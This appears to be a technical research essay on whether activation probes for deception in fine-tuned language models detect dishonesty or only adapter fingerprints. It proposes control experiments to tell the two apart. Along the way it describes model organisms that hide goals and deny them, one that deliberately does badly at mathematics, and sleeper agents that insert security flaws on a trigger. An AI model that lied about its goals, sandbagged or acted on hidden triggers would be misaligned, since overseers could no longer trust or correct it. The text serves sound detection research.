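In a toy adapter with r = 1 and α = 1, let A be the row (0.1, 0.02) and B the column (1, −2). For the input (5, 1), Ax is 0.52, so the adapter adds (0.52, −1.04). For the input (5, −1), Ax is 0.48, so the adapter adds (0.48, −0.96). The two additions are almost equal because both inputs have the same large first number.

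Averaged over many inputs, the added term is (α/r)BAx̄, where x̄ is the average input. The activations of real language models usually share a large component, so x̄ is far from zero and the adapter can use it to produce a nearly constant shift. A constant shift is an easy solution when every training example requires the same kind of change, but it isn't inevitable. If A were (0, 0.1), the toy adapter would respond only to the second number, and its additions for the two inputs would cancel out.

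The shift enters the running sum, so later layers inherit it. They also react to it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of how to detect hidden triggers in fine-tuned models, uses the approximation

shift at the last layer ≈ J × (shift at an earlier layer)

where J is a matrix that describes how small changes at the earlier layer affect the last one. Adapters in the layers between add shifts of their own.

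### Evidence for a nearly constant shift

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, measured what adapters add in Gemma 3 12B. They trained an adapter in a single layer for each of several tasks. In one task, the model learned to always choose the safer of two options, or always the riskier one. In another, it learned the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and could use them to work out which city the codename stood for.

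They then recorded the adapter's addition at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 780 pairs of additions had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter was therefore adding nearly the same direction in both texts, although the amount and sign could vary.

In a further test, they replaced the adapter with one fixed list of numbers. Lists extracted from the adapter for a numerical function worked in early layers about as well as the adapter, but less reliably. Lists trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on every task without a hidden trigger.

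An adapter can do more than add a fixed vector, though. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compared fixed vectors with LoRA as ways to improve models' mathematics. The vectors achieved most of the improvement, and LoRA achieved the rest in most cases. Zolfaghari's adapters also change the attention parts of the model, which Wang, Engels and colleagues did not change, so the shifts these adapters cause may vary more from text to text.

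### How small a shift a probe can find

A probe can get a nearly perfect score even when the shift in each number of the activation is tiny. In the earlier calculation with 4,096 independent numbers, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in each gave an AUC of about 0.82 before any averaging over tokens. If the difference is 0.1 instead, a probe that reads only one of these numbers has an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing.

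A probe that reads all of them can add them up, with a plus or minus sign depending on which way each one shifts. The shifts add up to 4,096 × 0.1 = 409.6. The random variation partly cancels, so its standard deviation is only √4,096 = 64. The average scores of the two groups are therefore d = 409.6 / 64 = 6.4 standard deviations apart, and the AUC, Φ(d/√2), is above 0.9999. (The √2 is there because the AUC compares one score from each group, and the difference between two random scores varies √2 times as much as a single score.)

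Correlations between the numbers can raise or lower this result. If the 4,096 numbers consisted of 256 groups of 16 identical numbers, a shift of 0.1 would give d = 1.6 and an AUC of about 0.87. But correlations can also make the probe more accurate, because a small shift is easier to detect in a direction along which texts vary little.

The calculation also assumes that the direction of the shift is known, but a real probe has to estimate it from examples. Suppose the probe has 650 texts from each variant and uses the difference between their average activations as its weights. For a shift of 0.1 the AUC is still above 0.9999, but for a shift of 0.02 it falls from 0.82 to about 0.62.

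### The training topic shows up in unrelated text

The shift can reveal something about the training data as well as the identity of the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F.
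- Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made them behave badly in other areas too.
- Six had learned a guessing game in which they hint at a secret word.
- One had learned to love cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers.

For each organism, Minder and colleagues ran the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's, then averaged the differences over all the samples. Because the text was the same, any difference had to come from the fine-tuning.

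The researchers used two main methods to interpret the result. One inserts the average difference into the model's activations during a simple prompt and records which words the model predicts. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training topic, depending on the type of model organism and the model. The other method adds the difference to the activations while the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks instead.

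Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each organism had been trained to do. When the agent could ask the models up to five questions, it found the broad objective in 91% of cases. Without any questions, it succeeded in 82%. The best agent without the activation differences succeeded in 39%, even with 50 questions.

Identifying the "broad objective" was easy, since for the false facts the agent only had to name the rough topic. For the bad-advice models, it could pass by saying "medicine" without noticing that the advice was bad. A grade of at least 4 out of 5 required more specific information, and the agent reached it for only 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the best agent without the activation differences. The differences therefore reveal the topic much more readily than they reveal what the model learned about it.

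The trace also appears in the model's output. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the models' next-token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and recovered words about baking from the cake model and words such as "kitten" from the cat model.

These results don't directly concern the first few layers. Minder and colleagues compared depths of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in two models, and found that the predicted words became more relevant with depth. They also repeated some of the training without LoRA, changing all the weights, and found slightly stronger traces, so the mark isn't unique to LoRA.

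### Why models learn the shift

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by raising the probability of cake-related words in whatever text it processes.

They tested this with an ablation in three models. They ran the same text through the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from the original. If the explanation is right, this swap should make predictions worse on the training documents and better on ordinary text.

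Removing the shift made predictions on the training documents worse in all three models, and in each it did much more damage than swaps along other directions. This comparison matters because ablations can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the direction removed. On ordinary text, removing the shift improved predictions in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2. It made them slightly worse in Gemma 3 1B, but swaps along other directions had a similar effect there, so that result is hard to interpret.

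The model uses the trace to predict text like its training data. But the trace need not contain the false facts themselves, since a bias towards words about baking would help predict any document about cakes, true or false.

If overfitting to one topic causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 samples reduced the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent scored higher on average than the grade for naming the broad objective. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 samples brought the trace down to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

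In the bad-advice models, by contrast, mixing in unrelated conversations weakened the trace of the training topic, but the bad behaviour largely persisted. The trace is therefore at least partly separable from the behaviour that the training produced.

Extra data mixed into fine-tuning can leave its own mark on a model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained model organisms with and without added chat data, then had another language model judge whether a piece of written reasoning came from the organism or its base model. Adding chat data made the two easier to tell apart in all six comparisons. The chat data contained a lot of formatting, and 11.1% of the resulting models' reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% of the base model's.

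### When there is no readable trace

Broad fine-tuning seems to leave much less detectable information in a model's activations. Minder and colleagues compared the base versions of three models (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B) with their chat versions, which have had extensive further training on conversations about many subjects. The differences between the two versions' activations were generally no more informative than either version's activations alone. The one exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases in Qwen, such as "on this basis", whose connection to chat training is unclear.

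Three models trained to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images were an intermediate case. Fine-tuning left a faint trace in their activations, but the agent could sometimes still identify the training objective.

Even narrow training doesn't always leave a readable trace. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They applied much the same test as Minder and colleagues. Without added chat data, every training method scored at least 0.989, where 1 means no relevant words. This may be because a quarter of the training cases lacked the patient trait and called for the ordinary answer, so a constant push towards the biased answer would have been wrong for them.

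This evidence limits what we can conclude about readable traces, but a probe doesn't need one. The tests for relevant words detect shifts that correspond to a recognizable topic, whereas a probe trained on labelled examples from two models can use any consistent difference, including one that corresponds to no word. None of these studies trained a probe to tell the chat model's activations from the base model's, so they don't show how well one would do.

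A model that became deceptive through long and varied training might lack the strong, simple mark that a narrow dataset leaves in a model organism. A probe that had learned to rely on that mark could therefore work on model organisms but fail on such a model.

### Recognizing a dataset

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) examines how specific the mark is to a dataset. Rane made 36 LoRA variants of one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with two training runs on each of 18 public datasets. The datasets covered medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing.

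All the variants processed the same 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." Rane summarized each variant's activations in 78 statistics, mainly the size of the average activation at each layer and how much activations varied between tokens. A logistic regression trained on one run per dataset identified the dataset used in each of the other runs with an accuracy of 1.000, compared with 0.056 for guessing.

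The two runs for a dataset used the same training examples, so the classifier might have recognized those particular examples. Rane checked this by adding a third run per dataset with a newly drawn sample, which for most datasets overlapped little with the first. The accuracy was still 0.981, so the mark reflects the dataset as a whole.

Predicting the domain of a dataset that the classifier had never seen was much harder. Accuracy was 0.611 (95% confidence interval 0.417 to 0.806), against 0.20 for guessing. The classifier mistook half of the medical variants for creative-writing ones, probably because both domains consist of English prose. These numbers come from one small model and five very different domains, and more similar domains would presumably be harder to tell apart.

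In a failed pilot from the same study, Rane tested domain prediction on second runs of datasets already used to train the classifier, and the accuracy was 100%. A control with shuffled labels showed that the classifier had only recognized the datasets. It could assign the label "medical" to a variant trained on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, without having learned anything about medical data in general. Zolfaghari's deception probes could have used the same shortcut, because recognizing the variant was enough to assign the label "dishonest".

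Variants can also be hard to tell apart by their answers alone. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on mathematics problems and applied each at eight strengths, from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the full adapter). Their classifiers used only the models' answers to 799 general prompts to choose between two possible sources.

| Model | Adapted or original? | Which of two neighbouring strengths? |
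|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58–60% | 51–53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68–70% | 55–57% |

The ranges cover four ways of analysing the text, from formatting to meaning, and guessing gives 50%. Neighbouring strengths therefore produced almost indistinguishable answers.

A probe could still use activations to tell such variants apart, even though they behave in almost the same way. At the first adapted layer, the shift in activations should be roughly proportional to the adapter's strength. If the full adapter shifts each of 4,096 independent numbers by 0.1 standard deviations, the shifts at strengths 0.4 and 0.6 differ by 0.02 standard deviations per number, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.82 when all the numbers are combined. This calculation is hypothetical, since Modarres and colleagues did not examine activations.

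### Three signals behind one score

A probe that separates two variants might be using one or more of three signals. Each signal would also appear in a different set of other models.

| Signal | Which other models would share it |
|---|---|
| Mark of one training run | none, not even a second run on the same data |
| Domain trace | models trained on data with a similar topic, style or format |
| Representation of the trained behaviour | models trained to behave the same way, even with very different data |

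Wang, Engels and colleagues provide evidence that a single training run leaves its own mark. They trained a fixed vector five times to teach the model the same function, changing only the random seed, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarities with one another. This is compatible with Rane's result that two runs on one dataset look alike, because Rane's statistics measure the size and spread of activations but not their direction. Two runs could match on those statistics and still shift the activations in different directions.

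The cake model's bias towards baking is a domain trace, and so is the resemblance that helped Rane's classifier recognize new datasets from a familiar domain.

A shift that appears on every text can also represent the trained behaviour. In the Gemma model that learned to choose the safer option, the adapter's direction corresponded to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Nothing in the training examples identified the safe option, so the model had to use its own concept of risk.

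The honest and dishonest variants in Zolfaghari's study answered the same kind of questions in the same format, so training would have left much the same trace of topic and format in both, and a probe could not use it to tell them apart. But true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation about four times as often as false ones, so the honest variant might lean towards "no" on every text, much as the cake model leans towards baking. A probe could use this difference in style, other marks of the two training runs, or a real representation of dishonesty, and the AUC would be the same whichever it used.

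More variants would help to separate these signals. If researchers fine-tuned several honest and several dishonest variants and tested the probe only on variants left out of its training, it could no longer rely on the mark of a particular run. If those variants were also fine-tuned on answers with different topics and style, a domain trace would not help it much either. Zolfaghari's main experiment had one variant of each kind per model, and the probes were trained on both.

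## Control experiments that separate a concept from a fingerprint

The usual controls for probes come from a debate about what probes measure, which began well before anyone built a deception probe. By 2019, many researchers were training probes to read grammar from a model's activations, and the probes were very accurate. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the grammar itself instead of finding it in the model.

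### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a second task with arbitrary answers. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If "dog" gets the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorize each word's tag.

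The accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task is the probe's selectivity. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that process context:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

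The linear and nonlinear probes have similar accuracy on the real tags. But the nonlinear probe can also memorize most random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags hardly changed.

The comparison of layers is relevant to early-layer deception probes because it shows that an earlier layer can score higher without representing grammar any better. Layer 1 gives the higher accuracy but the lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the embedding, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

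Low selectivity may mean that the probe is too powerful, or just that the model makes words easy to recognize. The control task is meant to measure only what the probe can learn by itself, so the choice of model shouldn't affect the result. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with GPT-2 and a copy with randomized weights. A linear probe got 48.8% of the random tags right on the trained model but only 35.8% on the copy. The probe was the same, so the difference must come from the activations.

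The measure is still useful for catching false positives. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained nonlinear probes to predict an object's colour from the activations of six models. For objects not seen in training, the right colour was among the probes' top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. Nadaf then trained control probes on the same objects with the colours randomly reassigned, and these scored 88% to 99%. There are few common colours, so a probe can ignore the object and still do well by guessing the most frequent ones. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted all six results as evidence that the models' activations contain the colour.

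In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, a probe for the first letter of a word reached 91%, compared with 35% for its control.

These controls catch a probe that succeeds without relying much on the model. They don't address fingerprints, because a fingerprint is present in the activations and a simple probe can read it.

### What shuffled labels can detect

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and train the probe again. Zolfaghari did this in the revised version of the study, and the AUC fell to between 0.495 and 0.500, which is chance level. This rules out some basic mistakes, such as testing the probes on their own training examples, where they could have scored well by memorizing the shuffled labels.

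Shuffling the labels can't distinguish a probe that detects dishonesty from one that detects the dishonest variant's fingerprint. Before shuffling, every activation from the dishonest variant has the label "dishonest". After shuffling, only about half of them do, so recognizing the variant no longer helps to predict the label, and neither does recognizing dishonesty. The AUC would fall to 0.5 whichever of the two the original probe had detected.

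Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by assigning each word one random tag, so every "dog" had the same tag. A probe could still succeed by recognizing words, and its success revealed that shortcut. The equivalent for a fingerprint is to give each variant a random label and apply it to all of that variant's activations. Rane's shuffled labels exposed a classifier that had only learned to recognize datasets, so all the runs on a dataset must have kept the same label.

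Two variants can be labeled "honest" and "dishonest" in only two ways, the original and its reverse. A probe that recognizes the variants gets a perfect score with either labeling, and so does a probe that recognizes dishonesty.

Zolfaghari also ran checks on the length and style of the answers, and on the grouping of examples by question. Length and style are plausible confounds, given how much Namjoo and colleagues could predict from surface features alone. Grouping keeps all the examples from one question in the same part of the data, so the probe can't benefit from having seen a question in training. In this dataset, memorizing a question would more likely have lowered the score, because each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, and the label memorized for one would be wrong for the other.

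All of these checks concern the texts, but the result to explain is the rise in AUC above the base models' scores. A fingerprint could cause that rise in texts of any length or style.

### Two adapters unrelated to honesty

One of Zolfaghari's controls does address the fingerprint. In it, a probe distinguished two adapters trained on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00 from layer 1 in all five models.

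The revised paper describes the data for these adapters as random splits. If so, the two adapters' training data did not differ consistently in topic, style or truthfulness, and the traces left by a single training run were enough for a nearly perfect score.

The labels in this control are as arbitrary as Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so it makes sense to subtract the control score from the probe score as they did. The honesty probes scored up to 1.000 and the control probes 0.99 to 1.00, which leaves a selectivity of about 0.01 at most. The honest and dishonest variants may still differ in some representation of honesty, but the probe would have scored about the same if they didn't, so its score is hardly evidence that they do. Zolfaghari considers this the most important result for interpreting similar studies, and recommends requiring the same control whenever a contrast is built from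 two fine-tuned variants.

An error in the first runs of this control made the scores look even more suspicious. The AUC was close to 1.0 even in conditions Zolfaghari had designed to be uninformative. Some activations were exact or near duplicates, which can happen when responses are short or follow a template. Cross-validation sometimes put one copy in the training data and another in the test data, so the probe could get the label right by matching the copies.

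Zolfaghari fixed the leak by keeping each cluster of duplicates in the same part of the data, for both the honesty probes and the control. The control's AUC was still 0.99 to 1.00, so the leak doesn't explain the fingerprint.

Assigning one random label to each cluster of duplicates would have revealed this leak, because the probe could then have scored well above 0.5 on meaningless labels. Shuffling the labels example by example would not have revealed it, since two copies of an activation would have received unrelated labels and matching them would not have helped the probe.

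### Why a small overlap proves little

The fingerprint and the honesty signal may both be present, with the honesty probe detecting only the honesty signal. To test this, Zolfaghari compared the direction that separates the honest and dishonest variants with the direction that separates the two unrelated adapters. The average cosine similarity was between 0.016 and 0.048, depending on the model, so the directions were almost at right angles. Zolfaghari concludes that the two signals are largely separable.

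That conclusion would follow if every pair of adapters differed along the same fingerprint direction. But each pair can have its own. Suppose an activation holds just four numbers, and each of four adapters adds 1 to a different one:

| Adapter | What it adds to every activation |
|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Dishonest | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Unrelated A | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Unrelated B | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

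The direction from honest to dishonest is (−1, 1, 0, 0) and the direction from A to B is (0, 0, −1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. But all four shifts are pure fingerprints, so a probe could separate either pair without any representation of honesty.

Real adapters seem to behave somewhat like this. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained five vectors to teach a model the same function, the vectors pointed in quite different directions. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026), a study of microscope slides, provides indirect evidence from image models. It found that the distance between two adapters' weights did not reflect how similarly they behaved, and attributes this largely to each training run starting from different random numbers.

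We can also work out how much overlap to expect by chance. For two random directions among d numbers, the cosine similarity roughly follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The average size of a value from such a curve, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. This gives

average overlap ≈ √(2/(πd))

The result is about 0.012 for Llama-3.1-8B (d = 4,096) and about 0.013 for Gemma-2-9B (d = 3,584). If Zolfaghari's values are averages of absolute values, they are roughly one to four times what chance would produce.

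Even the higher values needn't mean that the directions share anything. The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations vary mostly along a limited number of them, which makes chance overlaps larger. In the first version of the study, Zolfaghari estimated that Gemma-2-9B's activations effectively use between 94 and 234 dimensions, depending on the layer. Two random directions in 234 dimensions have an average overlap of 0.052, which is more than Zolfaghari found in any model.

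We would expect a small overlap whether the honesty probe reads honesty or a fingerprint, though a large one would have been strong evidence that it reads a fingerprint.

Zolfaghari also removed the direction of the unrelated fingerprint from the activations and measured how much worse the honesty probe became. The AUC was too close to its maximum to be useful, so Zolfaghari used the log-loss, the average penalty that a probe minimizes in training. The log-loss rose by between 3.7% and 23.4%, but it may have been very small before the removal, in which case the probe barely changed. If it started at 0.0100, for example, a 23.4% rise would bring it to 0.0123, and the probability the probe typically gives the right label would drop from 99.0% to 98.8%.

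Because of this rise, Zolfaghari says the confound can't be fully ruled out. The absence of a rise would not have ruled it out either. In the toy example, removing the direction from A to B changes only the last two numbers, so a probe that reads the fingerprint of the honest and dishonest adapters works as well as before.

The fingerprint to remove is that of the honest and dishonest variants themselves. It cannot be isolated with one variant of each kind, because the only available estimate is the difference between the two, which would also include any representation of dishonesty.

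### Crossing variants with texts

A better experiment has to break the link between the label and the variant. Jayabahu calls a set of training data "identified" with respect to two labels if the labels differ on some of the examples, so that a probe can learn one and not the other. A crossed design does this by running every answer, correct or wrong, through both variants. The table gives the scores of three imaginary probes, with 1 for "dishonest" and 0 for "honest":

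| Variant | Answer it processes | Probe that detects wrong answers | Probe that detects the variant | Probe that detects wrong answers only in the dishonest variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest | correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dishonest | wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Zolfaghari's data contain only the combinations in the top and bottom rows, as seems likely, all three probes get a perfect score. Testing them on the two middle rows would distinguish them. Researchers could also train a new probe on all four rows and label each example by whether the answer is wrong. Each label would then have equal numbers of examples from both variants, so a probe that detected only the fingerprint would have an AUC of 0.5.

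Crossing removes only the confound it targets. Jayabahu notes that adding examples on which two labels disagree rules out one wrong reading of the probe but doesn't identify a unique direction. A probe trained on all four rows could still rely on whether an answer opens with "no". In the bottom row, if researchers insert a wrong answer that the dishonest variant did not choose, the variant may be reading a false statement rather than lying.

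*Telling FIBS* used eight model organisms, all LoRA adapters on Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The researchers asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. Denying its own goal was a lie, while denying the others was honest. Both kinds of denial came from the same adapter, so a probe could not use the adapter's fingerprint to tell them apart.

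The probes could not identify a lie from its wording, because denying a particular goal was a lie for one model organism and honest for another. They were trained on a separate dataset of falsehoods, so they could not have memorized which goal belonged to which organism.

For five of the eight organisms, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two that secretly assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. Further tests suggested that the last organism may not have believed it had the goal it was denying. When the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, its AUC rose to 0.93.

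One organism was trained to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but it does this only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. With free users, it behaves like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, at a threshold that also flagged 2% of honest answers. The weights were the same in both cases, so a constant fingerprint can't explain the difference. The system prompts did differ, but only in the type of customer they described.

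A detector can also fail a test of this kind. Cooney and colleagues asked their organisms about the hidden behaviour and about similar things that the organisms had no reason to lie about. For example, they also asked the organism that hides its belief about the user's gender whether it knew the user's hair colour. Two activation probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers were right 81% to 85% of the time on base models instructed to lie, but only 50% to 65% of the time on the trained organisms, where guessing gives 50%.

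Losing a fingerprint doesn't explain that drop, because the prompted lies and the honest answers also came from a single model. The drop does show that a detector can't pass such a test just by recognizing an adapter.

### Testing on adapters the probe has never seen

Crossing two variants with the texts can show that a probe responds to the variant. It can't show whether the probe detects a general tendency to answer wrongly or the mark of one training run. That takes several adapters of each kind, with some left out of the probe's training. The expected AUC then depends on what the probe has learned:

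| What the probe detects | New texts, same adapters | New adapters, same training data | New adapters, training data with a different topic and style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks of particular training runs | near 1.0 | about 0.5 on average | about 0.5 on average |
| Domain trace | near 1.0 | high | about 0.5 on average |
| Representation of the trained behaviour | near 1.0 | high | high |

Zolfaghari's cross-validation corresponds to the column for new texts and the same adapters, where the probe scores near 1.0 whatever it has learned.

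The researchers must not retrain the probe on the new adapters, or it will learn their fingerprints. Jayabahu's experiments show how much retraining can matter even when the model's weights stay the same. Jayabahu gave one Llama-3.1-8B model 14 versions of the system prompt in the game with allies and rivals. Truth probes trained separately for each version, on conversations with allies, had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals. With a single fixed probe, the AUC was never below 0.875.

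One new pair of adapters would not be enough, because a fingerprint can match the labels by chance. Suppose the fingerprints of two new adapters differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 4,096 independent numbers, and averaging over 25 tokens raises this difference to 0.5. The two adapters will then typically be about 0.5 standard deviations apart along a random direction. A probe that uses this direction has an AUC of Φ(0.5/√2), or about 0.64, if the difference agrees with the labels, and about 0.36 if it is reversed. Both AUCs would reflect the fingerprint rather than honesty. The average AUC approaches 0.5 only over many pairs.

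*Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026), a paper on identifying stolen adapters, sets out a protocol that would also suit tests of deception probes. It requires at least five independently trained adapters for each task and adapter type, and no adapter or random seed may appear in both the calibration and test data. Uncertainty estimates must come from resampling whole deployed models, not individual queries. This matters for a deception probe because ten adapters that each process 800 texts yield 8,000 activations but only ten training runs from which to generalize.

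Having several adapters per class also allows a control like Hewitt and Liang's. There are 126 ways to divide ten adapters into two groups of five, and only one separates the honest adapters from the dishonest ones. Researchers could repeat the whole procedure for each division. If the real division gave a higher AUC on left-out adapters than the other 125, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 126.

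A first attempt could use Zolfaghari's three runs of Gemma-2-2B with little extra work. The runs produced three honest and three dishonest variants, so a probe trained on two runs could be tested on the third. Six variants can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so chance alone would produce even a perfect result 1 time in 10.

Training many adapters is practical. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) includes 104 control adapters in its benchmark for narrow fine-tuning that makes models misbehave more broadly. Each control has a harmful counterpart trained on the same prompts, in the same domain and format, but with different responses. The controls averaged −0.023 on the benchmark's measure of behaviour change, so fine-tuning on these domains and formats did not generally cause misbehaviour by itself.

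The Ministral-3-14B control, trained on secure code, scored 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090. The paper suggests that training on code in general may have caused this. The researchers might have concluded that harmless fine-tuning often changes behaviour if they had trained only that control, and they would have missed the exception if they had trained only one of the others.

The benchmark measures behaviour, not activations, but the same pairing would remove differences in topic from a probe's training data. Differences in the responses themselves would remain, such as how many open with "no".

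## Tests on new questions, new wording and other kinds of lies

A transfer test applies a probe to examples of a different kind from those it was trained on. A probe that relies on a quirk of its training examples should fail on examples without that quirk. But the test can't expose a quirk that both sets share, so its value depends on what differs between them. Zolfaghari changed the questions but kept the same adapters.

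### From misconceptions to exam questions

In the revised study, Zolfaghari trained the probes on TruthfulQA and applied them to MMLU exam questions without further training. The AUC was between 0.993 and 1.000 in four models and 0.9125 in Pythia.

The probes therefore can't have relied mainly on clues peculiar to TruthfulQA, such as true answers that open with "no".

A fingerprint would still be there, because every MMLU activation came from one of the same two variants. Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a contribution from the text and a contribution from the adapter, which is always −3 for the honest variant and +3 for the dishonest one:

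| Dataset | Contribution of the text | Scores for the honest variant | Scores for the dishonest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −1 to 1 | −4 to −2 | 2 to 4 |
| MMLU | 4 to 6 | 1 to 3 | 7 to 9 |

The AUC is 1.000 on both datasets, although this probe has no information about honesty. The MMLU exam questions raise all the scores, but this doesn't affect the AUC, which compares MMLU texts only with one another. A monitor that flagged every score above 0 would make no errors on TruthfulQA but would flag all of the honest variant's MMLU answers.

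A shared fingerprint could also explain why the TruthfulQA and MMLU directions were so similar. Suppose each direction is the sum of the same fingerprint and a difference between the texts, and that the two text differences are at right angles to the fingerprint and to each other. If the fingerprint is 2.5 times as long as either text difference, the cosine similarity of the two directions is

2.5² / (2.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.86

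In the first version of the study, the average similarity for Llama was 0.858.

Pythia's lower score also doesn't show whether the probe detects an adapter's fingerprint or a representation of dishonesty. Both can weaken on unfamiliar text, the fingerprint because what an adapter adds depends partly on its input. Only a test on new adapters would distinguish them.

### The paraphrase test

Zolfaghari also reworded the questions in three ways: changing individual words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all three tests, each of which had 106 examples. If half of the examples came from each variant, chance alone would typically move the AUC by about 0.06, so these scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

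Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends much more on the surface form of the training questions than on an abstract representation of honesty. That is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result, because a probe that depended on wording should have done worse on college physics than on reworded questions. A reworded question about cracking your knuckles has the same topic as the original and probably many of the same words, while a physics question has almost nothing in common with it.

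A fingerprint doesn't explain the drop either, as long as the adapters stayed the same. It would be present however someone phrased the question.

The adapters may not have stayed the same, however. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and notes that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had a different LoRA configuration from those in the main experiment. The possible explanations then make different predictions:

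| What the probe detects | MMLU, original adapters | Reworded questions, original adapters | Reworded questions, new adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the training questions | low | somewhat reduced | somewhat reduced |
| Mark of one training run | high | high | about 0.5 on average |
| Representation of dishonesty | high | high | high |

Of the three explanations, only the mark of a training run would account for both a high score on MMLU and a score near 0.5 on the reworded questions, provided that the reworded questions were tested with new adapters. With a single new pair of adapters, the mark can also match the labels slightly by chance, so a score of 0.59 would not be surprising. The drop would then have come from the new adapters and had little to do with paraphrasing.

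This is only a hypothesis, and it holds only if the probe was trained on the original adapters' activations and then applied to the new adapters' activations. If Zolfaghari trained a fresh probe on the new adapters, their fingerprint should have kept the AUC near 1.0, so the hypothesis would not explain the drop. An error in the rerun, such as a mismatch in how the activations were scaled, could also have caused it.

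Running the original questions through the adapters from the paraphrase test would help show whether the rewording caused the low score. If the same probe also scored about 0.5 on those questions, the rewording could not be the cause. If it scored about 1.0, Zolfaghari's interpretation would be much stronger, though the success on MMLU would still need an explanation.

### One model with a trigger

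When all the examples come from one set of weights, a constant fingerprint cancels out, because it raises or lowers every score equally.

In a well-known early study with this design, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tried to predict from the prompt alone whether a sleeper agent would misbehave. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then do something harmful. In the main example, the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws if the year is 2024.

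The researchers built one of their probes from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from that at the end of the "no" text, and used the difference as the probe's weights. Neither text mentioned a year or any code, yet the probe separated the dangerous prompts from the safe ones with an AUC of 0.993.

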